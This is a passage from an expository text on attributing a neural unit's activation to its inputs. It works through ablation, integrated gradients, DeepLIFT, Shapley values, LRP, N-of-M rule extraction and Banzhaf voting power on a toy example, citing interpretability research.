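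Interactions can be large in real models. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) ablated ten components that raise the confidence Qwen2.5-3B reports in its wrong answers. The individual effects summed to about 20.3, but ablating all ten together had an effect of 8.5. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating only the 26 in the known circuit for the name task. The other heads help when the circuit is intact and push towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

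The number of groups to test rises quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs have 1,023 possible groups, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. To reduce the number of tests, Kramár and colleagues suggest setting aside the components that already look important and ablating random subsets of the rest. If these ablations have little effect, any missed components are probably minor.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much changing one component at a time can leave undetermined. If the true relationship is a cubic polynomial and the components affect one another linearly, the polynomial for two components has 10 coefficients, but these changes provide only 7 independent constraints. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints. The undetermined part may still be small. When Kadu and colleagues changed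 both heads together on one connection in the GPT-2 circuit, the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

Another remedy is to average over many cases, since an input that is redundant in one may be decisive in another. An early example is the "activation difference" that Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, used to study networks trained on simulated particle collisions. The networks had to recognise stops, hypothetical partners of the top quark. For each input of a neuron, one takes a random case, replaces that input with its value from another random case and records the absolute change in the activation. The score is the average change divided by the standard deviation σ of the neuron's activation:

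ADᵢ = (1/σ) × average of |a(x) − a(x with xᵢ = xᵢ′)|

Five of the network's 19 input measurements stood out for one neuron in the second hidden layer. The angle of the second lepton (an electron or muon) scored 0.41, the missing momentum 0.35, the angle of the first lepton 0.27, and the momenta of the two leptons 0.17 and 0.11. The sixth-highest score was only 0.02. A simple linear combination of the top five measurements reproduced the neuron's behaviour fairly well, which supports the ranking.

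Suppose the three inputs of the example unit are independent and each is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 otherwise. The activation difference is then 0.51 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.19 for x₃. For the step unit with a threshold of 2, x₁ and x₂ now score 0.33 each instead of zero, because the other one is sometimes absent. But these scores describe the unit's behaviour over a dataset and no longer explain case A, and the absolute values hide that x₃ lowers the activation. Averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be removed in case A would still explain that case. This approach leads to Shapley values, which the next section covers.

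### Replacement values that never occur

If the inputs are always 0 or 1, mean ablation measures how the unit would respond to an input of 0.8, which never occurs. If one draws replacements from real cases instead, x₁ and x₂ are each 0 in a fifth of the draws. Replacing either one then lowers the activation by 0.4 on average, so they tie again, and mean ablation restored the order of the weights only because it used an impossible value.

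Using real values doesn't solve the problem, because those values may never occur together. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, no real case has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, but ablating x₁ in case A creates that combination. Roxlo and Reece's measure treats the inputs as independent, so it can give the second lepton more momentum than the first, even though they define the first lepton as the one with the most momentum. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates between real cases will eventually produce combinations outside the real ones, unless the real ones fill a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

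They also show how this can mislead. In a small ReLU network, a positive score means class A. To turn a class B case into class A, they add the average difference between the classes, and the score becomes positive as expected. But in one of the two class B cases, the entire score comes from a unit that is off in every natural case of either class. The network therefore reached the answer by a route it never normally uses, even though the experiment appears to confirm that it tells the classes apart along this direction.

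An unrealistic value can be harmless if later computations ignore the unrealistic part. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests for harm by forcing later neurons back into their usual ranges and checking whether the intervention still works. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen searched for interventions while excluding the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. About 30% of the successful interventions they found at the last token of a grammar task depended on out-of-range neurons. The test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is abnormal, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out harm in those models.

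The usual advice is to change the input as little as possible so that it stays realistic, but a small change can hide part of the mechanism. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt make models behave abnormally, and recommends swapping in similar tokens instead. In the name task, however, swapping the two names still leaves one name repeated, so heads that detect the repetition change their response little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one such head ranked second when the replacement prompt had three different names, but fell outside the top 26 when the two names swapped places.

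## The view that contributions are shares that must add up to the activation

On the third view, the inputs' contributions should add up to exactly the activation. Those given by the first two views don't always do so. In case A, the activation is 2, but the weighted terms of the three inputs sum to 8, and the effects of removing each input sum to 3.

This requirement needs a baseline. Suppose a unit has a bias of 3 and all its weights are zero, so its activation is always 3. Inputs that can't affect the unit should get no credit, but then the contributions sum to 0 instead of 3. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses a constant function like this to prove that contributions cannot always add up to the activation itself. They can, however, add up to the difference between the activation and its value at a baseline. If rᵢ is the baseline value of input i and cᵢ is its contribution,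 then

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = a(x) − a(r)

The requirement that contributions add up to the activation is called completeness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe it as a check that a method's accounting is comprehensive. They think it is clearly desirable when people use a network's output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a contribution. In case A, for example, a contribution of 1.25 from x₁ means that x₁ accounts for 1.25 of the total activation of 2.

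Completeness also prevents redundant inputs from all scoring zero, as they did for the step unit with a threshold of 2. That unit's activation in case A is 1 higher than at a baseline of zero, so the inputs' contributions must add up to 1.

The methods below all produce contributions that add up to the correct total, but they divide it differently. Unless stated otherwise, the baseline sets every input to zero, which gives the example unit z = −6 and a = 0.

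### Rescaling the weighted terms

The simplest way to get the right total is to shrink the weighted terms. Between the baseline and case A, the pre-activation rises by 8 and the activation by 2, so each point of pre-activation yields 0.25 points of activation on average. Multiplying the terms 5, 4 and −1 by 0.25 gives contributions of 1.25, 1.00 and −0.25. In general,

cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) · Δa/Δz

where Δa and Δz are the changes from the baseline. This is the Rescale rule of DeepLIFT, a method introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The ratio Δa/Δz resembles a derivative, but it covers the whole change instead of a tiny one. (When Δz is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the derivative.)

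In the JumpReLU version of the example, which has no bias, z and a both rise by 8, so the ratio is 1 and the contributions are the weighted terms. The edges into an active transcoder feature with no bias are therefore complete, with zero as the baseline. The first view and the Rescale rule give different contributions for such a feature only when it is off.

### Averaging the derivative along a path

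Sundararajan and colleagues propose a different calculation, called integrated gradients. All the inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, and each input's contribution is its total change times its average derivative along the way:

cᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂a/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

α is the fraction of the path covered. In case A, z = 8α − 6, so the unit is off until α reaches 0.75. The derivative for x₁ is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 5 for the last quarter, which averages to 1.25. The other two contributions are 1.00 and −0.25, so all three are the same as with the Rescale rule.

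The two always agree for a single unit with a continuous activation function. The derivative of a with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ times the slope of f, and z moves steadily from its baseline value z₀ to z₀ + Δz. So

cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ f′(z₀ + αΔz) dα = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) · [f(z₀ + Δz) − f(z₀)]/Δz

The last fraction is Δa/Δz. It is the same for every input, because all the inputs act on the unit through one number, z.

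Continuity matters because a derivative doesn't capture a jump. For the JumpReLU version, integrated gradients still gives 1.25, 1.00 and −0.25, which add up to only 2, while the activation is 8. For a step unit, it gives every input zero. The Rescale rule compares only the two ends of the path, so it remains complete in both cases.

In practice, one approximates the integral by taking the derivative at points along the path. With ten evenly spaced points, three fall in the active part in case A, and the contributions sum to 2.4. With twenty points, they sum to exactly 2. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and recommend adding steps if the total is off. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) shows that the error comes only from this approximation and rounding.

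### Averaging over the orders in which inputs arrive

One can also switch the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all of them. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. There are six orders in case A:

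| Order of arrival | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7/6 | 7/6 | −1/3 |

The first two inputs get equal shares although their weights differ. Neither can turn the unit on without the other, so whichever arrives second gets the credit, and each arrives second equally often. Once both are present, it doesn't matter which has the larger weight.

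If v(S) is the activation when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values, the general formula is

cᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The first factor is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An exact calculation requires running the unit on 2ⁿ sets, so with more than about twenty inputs people usually sample random orders instead.

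### Treating positive and negative terms differently

The Rescale rule shrinks positive and negative terms by the same factor. Shrikumar and colleagues also describe a second rule for DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, which lets the factors differ. It treats all the positive terms as one player and all the negative terms as another, and calculates the Shapley value for these two:

- The positive terms sum to 9. Added first, they raise z from −6 to 3 and the activation from 0 to 3. Added after the negative term, they raise the activation from 0 to 2. The average is 2.5.
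- The negative term is −1. Added first, it changes nothing, because the unit is off. Added second, it lowers the activation from 3 to 2. The average is −0.5.

The positive inputs then divide the 2.5 in proportion to their terms, so x₁ gets 1.39 and x₂ gets 1.11, while x₃ gets −0.50.

RevealCancel can help when an output depends on two features being present together. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated DNA sequences, in part to recognise whether patterns for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, were both present. In some sequences with both, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule gave the TAL1 pattern a zero or negative contribution. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

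Using RevealCancel in the earlier layers as well added noise, apparently because it can give credit to the inputs of a unit that is off. If x₃ were 4 in the example, z would be −1 and the activation 0. The Rescale rule would give every input zero, but RevealCancel would give 0.83, 0.67 and −1.50. These numbers are reasonable as an account of what kept the unit off, but they may only describe noise if the unit is a pattern detector and nothing resembling its pattern is present.

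Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the activation, called relevance, back to the inputs in proportion to their terms. In case A, x₁ gets 5/8 of the activation of 2, which is again 1.25. This version leaves the bias out of the proportions; a later section covers versions that include it. Another variant uses only the positive terms, so x₁ gets 5/9 of the activation, x₂ gets 4/9 and x₃ gets nothing, even though removing x₃ would raise the activation to 3.

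| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.25 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.25 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 1.39 | 1.11 | −0.50 |
| Shapley value | 1.17 | 1.17 | −0.33 |
| LRP, positive terms only | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0 |

Every row sums to 2, apart from rounding. The first four methods disagree only because of the threshold. If the baseline for each input is 0.8, the unit is on at the baseline and stays on no matter which inputs change. All four methods then give contributions of 1.0, 0.8 and −0.2.

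### The axioms behind the methods

Supporters of integrated gradients and Shapley values usually defend them with axioms, properties that any good method should have. Besides completeness, the main ones are:

- Sensitivity: if a case differs from the baseline in one input and the activation differs too, that input gets some credit. This follows from completeness.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the function gets zero.
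- Linearity: if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that always give the same output get the same contributions, however they are built.
- Symmetry: inputs that play the same role get the same credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues draw on a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among participants with different demands. According to the theorem, the methods that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance are the path methods, which add up derivatives along some route from the baseline to the case. Integrated gradients uses the straight route, which Sundararajan and colleagues prove is the only single route that always respects symmetry.

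The Shapley value averages over many routes from the baseline to the case. Each route switches inputs on one at a time, following the edges of a box that has the baseline at one corner and the case at the opposite one. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that this average also satisfies all the axioms, so the axioms don't determine which method to use. For min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

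If we consider only the corners of the box, the Shapley value is the only solution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, outlines the proof. Applied to case A, the proof splits the activations at the eight corners into the sum of two games. One has the value 3 when x₁ and x₂ are both present, and the other has the value −1 when all three inputs are. In the first game, x₃ gets nothing by the dummy axiom, so x₁ and x₂ each get 3/2 by symmetry and completeness. In the second, symmetry and completeness give each input −1/3. By linearity, we add the results to get 7/6, 7/6 and −1/3.

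The two methods define symmetry differently. x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable at the corners, since the unit needs both, but not between the corners. When x₃ = 1, setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 gives z = 0, while swapping those two values gives z = −0.5. Integrated gradients uses these intermediate values, so it can give x₁ more credit.

### What the choice of baseline decides

The baseline determines how much there is to divide and which inputs can receive any of it. An input that has its baseline value gets nothing from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or the Shapley value. These are the results of integrated gradients for case A with four baselines:

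| Baseline | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 2 |
| All inputs 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 1.6 |
| Case B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average over random cases | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.17 | 0.59 |

With case B as the baseline, only x₂ differs, so completeness alone determines the contributions, and they match those from counterfactual ablation. If case B is instead the case being explained and the baseline is zero, every input contributes zero, because the unit is off at the baseline, at case B and at every point between. The last row averages the contributions over every possible baseline, assuming as before that each input is independently 1 in 80% of cases. The total is small because the average activation is already 1.41.

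A baseline also removes the first view's dependence on where zero falls on an input's scale. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists as an axiom that shifting or stretching an input's scale should not change the contributions if one adjusts the baseline and the model to match. In the earlier example, recording x₂ on a shifted scale doubled its weighted term, but with a baseline of 1 on that scale, its contribution stays at 1.00.

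There is no general rule for choosing the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used a blank background, and for DNA they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. They warn that a near-zero output isn't enough, because tiny changes to a picture of a microscope can give it a zero score for "elephant". If the altered picture were the baseline, the contributions would partly reflect those changes.

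A black image can be used as the baseline because it seems to contain no signal. Black pixels can then never get credit, even when the network recognises a dark shape. Sarpong and Commey report an earlier finding that a zero baseline and an average-image baseline can give most features opposite signs for the same model and image. They recommend using a blurred or average image. In a language model, an embedding of all zeros doesn't correspond to any token, but Sundararajan and colleagues use it as the baseline, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

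Calculating Shapley values also requires deciding what it means for an input to be absent. An absent input can be set to a baseline value regardless of the other inputs, or treated as unknown and averaged over the values it usually has given the inputs that are present. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 1, so x₁ gets credit under the averaging definition even when it is added first. Under the baseline definition, x₁ gets no credit when it is added first, but the calculation uses combinations of inputs that never occur. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing disagreement over which definition is better and ask researchers to state which one they used.

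### Shares in deep networks

Extending these rules to several layers requires a way to combine them. DeepLIFT runs the baseline through the whole network to find each unit's baseline activation. It then calculates a multiplier m for each connection, which is the contribution divided by the input's change from its baseline. If an input x reaches a target t through units y₁, y₂ and so on, the multipliers combine by a chain rule, just as derivatives do:

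m(x→t) = m(x→y₁) m(y₁→t) + m(x→y₂) m(y₂→t) + …

Completeness carries over because the contributions to each yⱼ add up to yⱼ's change from the baseline, and the contributions of the yⱼ add up to the change in t.

Suppose the example unit feeds an output F that equals its activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. In case A the activation rises by 2 and F rises by 1, so the multiplier is 0.5. The contributions to F are 0.625, 0.5 and −0.125, half those to the unit. The derivatives of F with respect to the inputs would all be zero in case A, because F is flat there.

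Integrated gradients gives the same answer for this network, but the two methods can disagree in larger ones. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that always have the same output:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

With x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, both networks output 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second, so it breaks implementation invariance. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as invariant in one table and only conditionally invariant in another; this example shows that the first entry is wrong. Whether the lack of invariance counts against DeepLIFT depends on the purpose, since someone studying a network's internal mechanism may want different answers for different mechanisms.

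Integrated gradients can also show how much of an input's contribution passes through a particular hidden unit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call this quantity conductance. For input i and hidden unit y it is

Condᵢ(y) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Of the two derivatives in the product, the first measures how strongly the unit affects the output and the second measures how strongly the input affects the unit, both at the same point on the path. In the network above, x₁ has a conductance of 0.625 through the example unit. This is half its contribution of 1.25 to the unit's activation, because the output stops responding once the activation reaches 1. If x₁ also fed the output directly with a weight of 2, its total contribution to F would be 2.625, of which 0.625 would flow through the unit.

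Dhamdhere and colleagues applied conductance to an image classifier and traced the conductance of particular filters (groups of units that respond to the same pattern across the image) back to the pixels. In pictures with different labels, one filter's conductance came from glare and another's came from red areas.

Adding up a unit's conductance over all inputs gives its total conductance, which measures the unit's importance to the output. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, prove that this is the same as applying integrated gradients to the hidden layer itself. The proof takes three steps:

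1. On the straight path, xᵢ − rᵢ is the rate at which input i changes as α increases, so one can write it as dxᵢ/dα.
2. Move the sum over the inputs inside the integral. It becomes ∫ (∂F/∂y) · Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα.
3. By the chain rule, the sum over i is dy/dα, the rate at which the unit's activation changes. What remains is ∫ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα.

This is the formula for a path method, with the hidden units in place of the inputs, but the hidden layer's path is usually not straight. The example unit stays at 0 for three quarters of the way and then rises to 2. The result also makes the calculation much easier, because it only requires multiplying the derivative at each step by the change in the unit's activation and adding up the products. Dhamdhere and colleagues had found their own version so slow that they limited one experiment to 100 images.

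*LIG* (2026) instead draws a new straight path for each layer of a transformer. It measures how much each token's vector contributes to the vectors in the next layer, then divides the results by their total so that they sum to 1. Completeness then holds from each layer to the next, but the hidden layers no longer follow the path they would take if the original inputs changed gradually.

LRP has worked layer by layer from the start. Each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs, and each input adds up what it gets from all the units it feeds. *HiLRP* (2026) gives a short proof that the total stays the same. The proportions in which a unit divides its relevance sum to 1, so the shares it passes back add up to its own relevance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that biases can absorb some of the relevance, as can the small constants added to avoid dividing by numbers near zero.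 In transformers, attention and normalization also keep the total from being preserved, because their effective weights vary from case to case. Several versions of LRP deal with this by holding the attention pattern and the normalization statistics fixed, as attribution graphs do. *CRANE* (2026) uses a transformer version to score how much individual MLP neurons matter when a multilingual model processes a particular language.

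Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combine LRP with attribution patching, the derivative shortcut from the previous section. In LRP, a component's relevance is its activation times a propagation coefficient ρ. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), puts this coefficient where attribution patching has the derivative:

RelP score = (activation in the other case − activation in the original case) × ρ

With LRP's positive-terms rule, ρ is 1.11 for x₁ in case A of the example unit, so the estimated effect of setting x₁ to zero is −1.11. The derivative gives −5, and the true effect is −2. With LRP's most basic rule, which counts the bias as a term, ρ equals the derivative for an active ReLU unit, so the two methods agree there. Any differences then come from parts of the model for which LRP has special rules, such as attention, normalization, and smooth or gated units. RelP estimates the effect of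 an intervention, so its scores need not add up to the total change in the output.

### Too many rules give the right total

The main objection to this view is that completeness excludes very little. Giving each input a contribution of 2/3 in case A would satisfy it, although x₃ lowers the activation. An unlimited number of more sensible rules also satisfy it. For example, LRP's γ-rule multiplies the positive terms by 1 + γ before working out the proportions. With γ = 0, the contributions are 1.25, 1.00 and −0.25. With γ = 1, they are 1.18, 0.94 and −0.12, and as γ grows they approach 1.11, 0.89 and 0. They add up to 2 every time, so completeness can't determine which value of γ is right.

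An input's contribution can also shrink because another input is present. In an example from an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), a sigmoid unit adds two inputs. If one is 100 and the other is 0, the first contributes 0.5. If both are 100, each contributes 0.25, because one input alone already brings the sigmoid almost to its maximum. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend dividing up the pre-activation in such cases, which effectively returns to the first view.

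Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make a more general criticism in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that for moderately rich classes of models, any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. For example, suppose a network has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 2 in the actual case. Completeness requires the input's contribution to be 2 whatever the network does in between, so we can't tell from the contribution whether raising the input a little further would raise or lower the output. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly.

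For a single ReLU unit, an input's contribution under the Rescale rule never has the wrong sign, because the activation never falls when the pre-activation rises. The size of the contribution can still mislead. In case A, the contribution of x₁ is 1.25, but removing x₁ lowers the activation by 2, and the derivative with respect to x₁ is 5.

Defenders reply that the methods give different results because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods share the same baseline, path and definition of absence, and that otherwise it reflects those choices. For the product x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients gives each input 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0), but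 gives everything to x₂ if the baseline is (1, 0). Both results are correct, because the second measures only the effect of raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 1.

This reply is convincing for baselines, since people can usually say what they want to compare a case with, but it works less well for paths. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can use the same baseline for case A and still disagree about whether x₁ contributed more than x₂. Integrated gradients raises the inputs together, while the Shapley value adds them one at a time in a random order. The unit received them all at once, so nothing that happened in case A favours either path. The kind of input may help in choosing between them. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the intermediate values that integrated gradients relies on never occur, which is a reason to prefer the Shapley value. If the inputs are feature activations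 that vary continuously, intermediate values are normal, and it makes more sense to give more credit to the input with the larger weight.

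## The view that inputs count through the sets that cross the threshold

With inputs of 0 or 1, the example unit is active when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and inactive otherwise. If we only want to know whether the unit is active, this explains it completely without assigning a number to either input. Neither input can activate the unit alone, so we have to name them together, as a set that is sufficient to activate it.

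Scores for single inputs can hide which sets of inputs are enough to activate a unit. The step units with thresholds of 6 and 2 have the same weights, but their sufficient sets differ in case A. The unit with a threshold of 6 needs {x₁, x₂}, while either {x₁} or {x₂} is enough for the unit with a threshold of 2. Yet if we count "active" as 1 and "inactive" as 0, the Shapley values are the same for both units, with 1/2 for x₁, 1/2 for x₂ and 0 for x₃.

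### Searching every set

In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1991) call the simplest method for finding such sets SUBSET. For each unit, it searches for sets of incoming links whose weights guarantee that the unit's total input exceeds the threshold. The method assumes that activations are always close to 0 or 1, so each link passes on either its whole weight or nothing.

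The guarantee has to hold whatever values the other inputs take. In the example, x₁ and x₂ contribute 9, and x₃ can reduce the total only to 8, which is still above the threshold of 6. If the weight of x₃ were −4, the total could fall to 5, and the rule would have to be "x₁ and x₂ and not x₃". *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a method that first finds sets of positive links whose combined weight exceeds the threshold, then looks for sets of negative links that would cancel the excess in each case. The resulting rule requires that none of these negative sets be fully active.

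A unit with n links has 2ⁿ sets of links, so each additional link doubles the search. A unit with 20 links has about a million sets. Practical versions therefore limit the search. According to Towell and Shavlik, an earlier program by Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for a single output unit.

A complete search can list too many sets to read. If 20 links have equal weights and it takes any 10 of them to cross the threshold, the search lists 184,756 minimal sets, all of which could be summarized as "any 10 of these 20".

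### N-of-M rules

Towell and Shavlik's own algorithm looks for rules of that compact form, "at least N of these M inputs are active". (Later papers often swap the letters.) It treats links with similar weights as interchangeable. Their example is a unit Z with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights near 6.1, and the links from B, D, E and G have weights near 1.1. The algorithm has six steps:

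1. Group the links by weight. Each link starts as its own group, and the two closest groups merge until no two are less than 0.25 apart. This leaves a group of three strong links and a group of four weak ones.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, 6.1 or 1.1.
3. Remove any group that can't affect whether the unit is active. Two strong links supply 12.2, which is enough without help. One strong link and all four weak ones supply 10.5, which is not enough. The weak links therefore never matter, and the algorithm drops them. In less clear cases, it sets each group to zero on every training example and drops the groups that never make a difference.
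4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when units are active. Unit Z doesn't need this.
5. Write the unit as a rule: Z is active if 6.1 times the number of active inputs among A, C and F is more than 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule where possible. Here it becomes "2 of A, C, F".

The rule depends on the threshold as much as on the weights. If the threshold were 10.4, one strong link and all four weak ones would be enough to cross it, so "2 of A, C, F" would be wrong for three of the 128 possible combinations of inputs.

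Weaker links matter more often in a unit from Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. The unit has a threshold of 10, three weights near 6.1, and four weaker weights that the rule averages to 3.2. Under the rule, it activates with two strong links, one strong and two weak links, or all four weak links. Averaging introduces a small error. The weaker weights actually range from 3.1 to 3.5, and the largest three add up to 10.1, which is enough to activate the unit. With the averaged weights, those three add up to only 9.6, and the unit stays inactive.

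### How well the rules worked

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two tasks from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. The other was to recognise splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it removes when making a protein. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the examples into ten parts and testing on each part in turn with a network trained on the other nine. They repeated this eleven times.

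On the test examples, the N-of-M rules made significantly fewer errors than the SUBSET rules in both tasks, and were at least as accurate as the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik think this is because dropping weak links removes accidental patterns that the network had picked up from its training examples.

The 1993 paper, which used ten repetitions, also measured how often the rules agreed with the network on the training examples:

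| Task | N-of-M | SUBSET |
|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | 93% | 86% |
| Promoters | 99% | 87% |

SUBSET produced over 300 rules for each task. The N-of-M algorithm reduced a promoter network with about 3,000 links to nine rules, though several still contained weights.

However, the agreement came mostly from examples that the network classified correctly. When the network was wrong, the N-of-M rules gave the same answer only 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters. The rules may therefore be good classifiers, but they don't reproduce most of the network's mistakes.

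The networks were also unusually easy to describe because Towell and Shavlik built them from rules in the biological literature, which they translated into units and weights before training. Most units therefore began with a known meaning and behaved like switches. Towell and Shavlik say the method is limited to such networks because randomly initialized ones violate its assumptions. When Towell and colleagues added units with random starting weights, they sometimes had to steepen the activation function during training to make these units behave like switches too.

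Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tried similar rules on ordinary image classifiers. They chose a cutoff for each neuron, above which it counts as active, and sorted its inputs by the size of their weights. They considered only rules about the top few inputs, such as "3 of the top 5", which leaves roughly n² rules to test for n inputs instead of an exponential number.

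In the final layer, rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units were often over 99% accurate. Odense and d'Avila Garcez found no accurate rules of any length in the layer before it. They suggest that these neurons have many inputs that are individually too weak to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. For such neurons, the weighted sum is probably a better description than any short list of sets.

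### Weight and voting power

A threshold unit with inputs of 0 or 1 works like a weighted vote, with weights as votes and the threshold as the quota. In voting, a large weight doesn't always bring much power. In 1965, John Banzhaf analysed the board of Nassau County, New York, treating its six members as having 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, with 16 needed to pass a measure. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a measure, and nothing could pass without two of them. The member with 7 votes was therefore as powerful as those with 9, and the member with 3 votes had no power.

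The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter is critical to a winning group, meaning that the group would lose without that voter. A voter's index is the number of winning groups to which that voter is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters. In Nassau County, the index is 1/3 for each of the three largest members and 0 for the others.

In the example unit, the winning groups are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₂, x₃}. Inputs x₁ and x₂ are critical to both groups, and x₃ is critical to neither. The index is therefore 1/2 for x₁, 1/2 for x₂ and 0 for x₃, although the weights are 5, 4 and −1. Adding x₃ never changes whether the unit is active, but it lowers the activation from 3 to 2 when x₁ and x₂ are present.

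The index can include this effect if we choose a level above zero. For example, the activation is above 2.5 only if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. If we count x₃ = 0 as a vote in favour, all three inputs are critical to the only winning combination, so each has an index of 1/3 even though their weights differ in size.

Another method averages an input's effect on the activation over all combinations of the other inputs. This gives 1.25 for x₁, 1.25 for x₂ and −0.25 for x₃. Unlike Shapley values, these averages don't add up to the activation; their sum is 2.25 instead of 2.

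For Towell and Shavlik's unit Z, we can count how many of the 64 combinations of the other six inputs leave a given link to decide whether the unit is active:

| Threshold | One strong link (6.1) | One weak link (1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9 | 32 | 0 |
| 10.4 | 31 | 3 |

At the lower threshold, a strong link has about ten times the power of a weak one, but only about 5.5 times the weight.

The Banzhaf index treats all combinations as equally likely, which is rarely true of a network's inputs. Like the Shapley value, it gives the same result for the example unit and the step unit with a threshold of 2. More realistic probabilities can distinguish the two units. Suppose each input is independently 1 in 80% of cases. When x₂ is 1, which happens in 80% of cases, x₁ determines whether the example unit is active. For the step unit, x₁ does so only when x₂ is 0, which happens in 20% of cases.

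### Minimal sufficient sets

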